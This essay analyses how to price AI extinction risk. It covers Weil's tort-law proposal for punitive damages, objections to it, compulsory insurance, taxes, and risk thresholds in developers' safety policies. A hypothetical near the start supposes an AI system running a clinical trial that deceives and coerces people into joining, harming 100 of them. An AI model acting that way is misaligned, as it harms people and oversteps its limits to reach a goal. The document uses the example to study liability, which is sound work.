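A developer that endangers everyone bears only a tiny part of the expected harm. Economists call the rest an externality, and they usually propose making the developer pay for it. After an extinction, there would be no court to order the payment and nobody to receive it. The damages from much smaller disasters would also exceed what a company could pay. Weil told the AXRP podcast that, as he understands it, liability insurance is available only up to around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover 1,000 deaths.

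Suing before the harm occurs is difficult too. According to *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, American law seldom relies on speculation about what might kill people and mostly serves to stop people from repeating what has already killed someone.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes collecting the money after smaller accidents instead. Tort law lets people sue for injuries other than breaches of contract. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's harm, and sometimes add punitive damages. Weil would use punitive damages to charge a developer for the catastrophe its system risked but did not cause.

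In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The court finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), so each of the 100 people harmed receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

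The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024). A plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is all the compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. EP measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's type of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they lower that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average EP across all the compensable injuries.

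In the clinical trial example, the developer pays the full $2 billion only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked.

The formula avoids this error if CT is the harm expected before deployment. If a system has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of harm, CT is $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives $200 million, and the total award is $20 billion. The developer's expected payment is then the correct $2 billion. But Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would reintroduce the error.

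Weil would charge one millionth of "the value of human extinction" for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, but he gives no figure for that value. As with the company in his podcast example, a linear price would make the charge $82 billion, or $13 billion with a VSL proportional to income.

Even for small extinction risks, the same method produces awards that nobody could collect. Weil's full paper assumes that insurance could cover at most $1 trillion of harm. At $10 million a life, an award of that size corresponds to an extinction risk of only 1 in 82,000, or 1 in 820,000 if the smaller accident had a 1 in 10 chance of happening. In the AXRP interview, Weil concedes that the award would be too big if the risk had been 50 per cent, and contrasts this with risks of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. But even a risk of 1 in 1,000 would call for an award of $82 trillion, or $13 trillion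 with the VSL scaled to income. Raising an award beyond the value of everything a company owns does not deter the company any further.

Extinction Bounties, an anonymous website that proposes fines for developing advanced AI, performs the same multiplication and concludes that no person or company could pay the resulting fine. It suggests that $1 million per person per day would be enough to deter AI researchers, because they could pursue other careers. A fine meant to stop an activity only has to exceed what people gain from it, so it can be set without putting a price on extinction. Weil needs that price because he wants developers to go ahead whenever the benefits exceed the harm they risk.

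His damages also do not compensate the people exposed to the catastrophe. In the clinical trial example, the 100 participants receive the whole $2 billion, so everyone else who could have died receives nothing.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

The proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If developers expect their systems either to work safely or to kill everyone, they will not expect to pay damages. Weil accepts this, and also accepts that developers might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The ratio EP/EA is meant to discourage this by raising damages for the injuries most closely tied to a catastrophe, but it would be very hard to measure.

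Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate it, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. He thinks juries can make large errors as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because developers would still expect to pay about the right amount. That condition is hard to meet when experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of thousands.

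Existing law is a further obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensatory damages. The punitive award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensatory damages. Weil adds in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that no court has based punitive damages on a harm that did not occur, and that legislation is more likely than the courts to make the change.

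Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role than Weil does. They see tort law as a way to fill gaps until the government regulates AI, and they suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. The Act requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance and limits their liability, so the public bears the cost of the worst accidents. Weil replied that AI developers should bear the cost of the worst outcomes themselves, because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe.

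Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should gradually extend negligence law, under which a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Weil prefers strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was. He argues that a court in a negligence case would consider whether the developer skipped a known precaution, but not whether it should have built the system at all. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that litigation can increase catastrophic risk under some conditions, and argues that the law should sometimes remove liabilities as well as add them.

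Negligence law can also require a price on extinction. American judges sometimes use the Hand formula, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Johnson showed that if the loss of humanity is infinite, a risk of exactly zero costs nothing, but a risk of one in a trillion has an infinite cost and would justify any precaution. The linear price avoids this. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-trillion risk to 8.2 billion people costs $82,000.

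### Insurance and taxes

Some developers don't believe that AI could kill everyone, so the threat of damages would not make them more careful. Weil would therefore require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself would not be allowed to deploy. According to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), he was still proposing strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in February 2026.

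An insurer would charge only for accidents after which people could still sue, because it would never have to pay a claim for extinction. The premium would reflect the extinction risk only if courts could award punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes for those accidents, so the insurance requirement can't replace such damages.

A developer would pay a tax before deployment, whether or not an accident followed. A regulator could set the tax at the linear price, for example $82 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, but the risk is hard to measure. A government can tax carbon dioxide by weight because every tonne does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size may carry very different risks, depending on how carefully the companies built them. Weil points out that a regulator able to measure the risk well enough to tax it could simply decide whether to allow the system.

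### Setting a limit in a safety policy

A developer's safety policy sets out when the company will stop or add safeguards. Koessler and colleagues distinguish two kinds of limit such a policy can contain. A capability threshold is something a system can do, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that the company will accept.

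By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies with capability thresholds, though Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. Koessler and colleagues found that companies appeared to have no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. OpenAI called its limits risk thresholds, but defined them by capabilities. The closest thing to a cost-benefit rule was a promise in Google's 2018 AI principles to proceed only where the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but kept the option of defining these by capabilities.

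Older industries do set limits on the probability of failure or death. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a plant as unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and as broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

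Many regulators use that same figure of 1 in a million a year for the risk to an individual, but they often set separate, stricter ceilings for accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable annual probabilities from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion.

The next table applies these ceilings to extinction. In the last two rows, the permitted probability is assumed to be inversely proportional to the number of deaths. The right-hand column gives the linear price of the permitted risk at $10 million a life.

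| Ceiling | Highest permitted annual risk of extinction | Linear price of that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk of 1 in a million | 1 in a million | $82 billion |
| 1,000 deaths at 1 in a million | 1 in 8.2 trillion | $10,000 |
| 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 820 quadrillion | 10 cents |

Regulators wrote these rules for single plants, tunnels and transport routes, so no row in the table is a recommendation for AI. But the table shows that copying a ceiling from another industry hardly narrows the choice. A ceiling on individual risk doesn't account for how many people would die together. The strictest ceiling on mass accidents would rule out a risk that people would accept for a total of ten cents.

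Under a cost-benefit test, a system that brought the world $5 trillion of benefits a year would pass at any annual extinction risk below about 1 in 16,000, roughly 60 times the individual ceiling. The limit rises with the benefits, so the developer's forecast of those benefits largely determines how much risk it may take. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators used aviation companies' revenues to estimate benefits. They note that this method would work poorly for AI, because revenues leave out much of the value of scientific discoveries.

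Regulators can also judge a safety measure by its cost per unit of risk removed. Under a British rule that spread to other countries, companies must keep certain risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep reducing a risk until the cost of the next measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. This requires estimating what each measure costs and achieves, but not the benefits of the whole industry.

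Suppose a developer would lose $5 billion by waiting six months for better tools to inspect its system, and the delay would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only Americans count, the reduction is worth $3.3 billion, so the delay fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The British rule might still require it, since $5 billion is hardly out of all proportion to $3.3 billion. If people everywhere count, the reduction is worth $13 billion or $82 billion, and the delay passes both tests.

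A developer could take every safety measure that was worth its cost and still leave a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Many industries address this problem by combining a ceiling on risk that no company may exceed with a duty to keep reducing the risk below it, an approach that suits extinction risk well. The VSL can price small further reductions, but it can't be used to set the ceiling if no amount of money would persuade people to accept a risk that large. Setting the ceiling is a political decision about how much risk may be imposed on people who have not agreed to it.

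Both rules need probability estimates, which are unreliable for AI. Airlines can draw on long accident records, while AI developers have few past incidents to learn from and an incentive to report low figures. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, until the estimates improve, companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a system.

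### How to judge a published price

Five checks show whether a price suits a decision. Extinction Bounties is a useful test case because it prices the harm of a one-in-ten risk of extinction at $8.2 quadrillion.

1. Find out whose risk the price covers, and whose VSL it uses. This one covers 8.2 billion people but gives them all an American VSL. Scaling the VSL to income lowers the total to about $1.3 quadrillion.
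2. Divide the price by the number of people and compare the result with what one person has. The scaled figure is $160,000 each, about twelve times the world's average output per person. A linear price above a tenth of a year's income needs the working test if people must pay within the year.
3. Check whether the decision adds the risk or removes it. As a payment to remove a one-in-ten risk, $1.3 quadrillion is too high. As compensation for adding one, it is too low, and there may be no sum that is high enough.
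4. Ask what wealth people could draw on. By the working test, they would pay up to $111 trillion to remove the risk out of one year's output, or about $1,140 trillion out of forty years' output.
5. Identify who would actually pay, and when. Extinction Bounties calculated its figure as a fine on developers, none of which could pay it. A government could only raise money on that scale by taxing the people at risk.

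The website's $82 billion price for a one-in-a-million risk is much easier to defend. Most people could afford their $10 share, and the price for adding the risk is nearly the same as the price for removing it. The main doubt is whether to use an American VSL for everyone.
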